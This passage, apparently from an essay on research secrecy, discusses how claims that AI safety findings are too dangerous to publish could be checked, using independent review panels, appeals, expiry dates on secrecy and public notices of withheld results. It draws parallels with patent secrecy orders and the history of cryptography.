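All these rewards give people a reason to call their results dangerous. The main objection is that people can use the label to hide work that is weak, wrong or embarrassing. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay on AI research, argues that people gain status by claiming to have an "infohazard", or information hazard, and that nobody can challenge them. It says there are "only positive incentives to claim infohazards and no feedback from reality". Some people will exaggerate cynically, but others will never find out that their result was already known or didn't work.

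Companies have stronger motives to keep findings secret and already keep much of their safety work internal. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, compare AI developers' control over evidence about their products' risks with the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries.

People can sincerely overestimate a danger, as happened with public-key cryptography. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned in a classified journal that open publications on the subject would make it harder for the agency to intercept messages and would erode its technical lead. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, says that despite such fears "the cryptologic world did not end" and the agency went on doing its job.

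Employers would soon learn to discount claims that nobody had checked. Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants have an important finding they can't publish, and all 20 mention it. Another 20 also claim to have one, but their findings are weak, so only half of the 40 claims are strong. If an independent reviewer approves 90 per cent of the strong findings and 10 per cent of the weak ones, 18 of the 20 approved claims will be strong. Honest finders therefore have as much reason as anyone to want claims to be checked.

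### Testing the claim that a result is dangerous

The most important safeguard is that somebody other than the finder or her employer decides whether a result is hazardous. Governments have not really tried this, since the agency that wants a patent kept secret also makes the decision. In 2018 the Federation of American Scientists noted that the criteria then in use were unpublished. METR's assessment of Anthropic's redactions came closer to an independent decision. Wasil and colleagues suggest review boards inside AI companies, but they worry that a member who opposed a paper the leadership wanted to publish might fear retaliation. A member who said an embarrassing result was safe to publish could have the same fear.

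An independent panel would also need a narrow written definition of a hazard. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a forum post about biological security, even senior professionals disagree about what counts as one, which leaves junior ones unsure what they may say. In an internal policy it published, the AI company Conjecture says the hazards that concern it are findings that speed up the development of powerful AI. Avoiding that may be a good reason for secrecy, but the same findings could be commercially valuable, and a company could easily confuse the two motives.

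Researchers and outsiders could also have a right of appeal. Wasil and colleagues would let a team argue that the benefits of publishing its work outweigh the risks. This helps researchers who want to publish, but others may be glad to keep a poor result hidden, so outsiders should be able to challenge the label too. Americans can already do something similar with government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the contents pages of the secret cybersecurity journal were released, though with many titles missing. An appeal panel for AI findings could read the whole file and publish only its ruling.

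Expiry dates on secrecy would shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep a finding secret. Ellis wrote that GCHQ's cryptographers normally revealed a secret only after somebody had clearly shown that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". He wrote his history in 1987 and left out every technique that was not already public, yet it stayed classified for another ten years, a delay GCHQ would have had to justify under an expiry rule.

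The United States has tried putting expiry dates on secrecy, with disappointing results. Patent secrecy orders last only a year, but PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* says the government can keep renewing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,155 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2023. Over the next year the patent office imposed 356 more and rescinded 40, which left 6,471. These figures imply that no orders simply lapsed, so renewal seems to be routine. The government also adopted a maximum period of secrecy for most classified documents. Steve Garfinkel, who oversaw the classification system, thought the rule had "a lot more exceptions than I would have wanted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Remembering Steve Garfinkel*.

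If a jailbreak has no fix, the expiry date on its secrecy could be the date of a review. A new panel with no stake in the earlier decision would read the file, release whatever has become safe, and explain publicly why it is withholding the rest.

The most frequently tried remedy is a public notice that a withheld result exists. Anthropic's ledger and Project Zero's log give notice of individual flaws, while the patent office publishes only totals. The student's notice could give a hash, the date, the name of the panel that classified her finding and the date of the next review, without naming the model or the type of weakness. If even that seemed likely to prompt others to search for the weakness, the panel could include her finding in an annual total and give her the signed statement privately.

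With such notices, a panel that opened old files could also publish how many of the findings had proved real, new and as dangerous as their finders claimed. A researcher whose withheld results repeatedly proved weak would then lose standing, just as she would have if she had published them.
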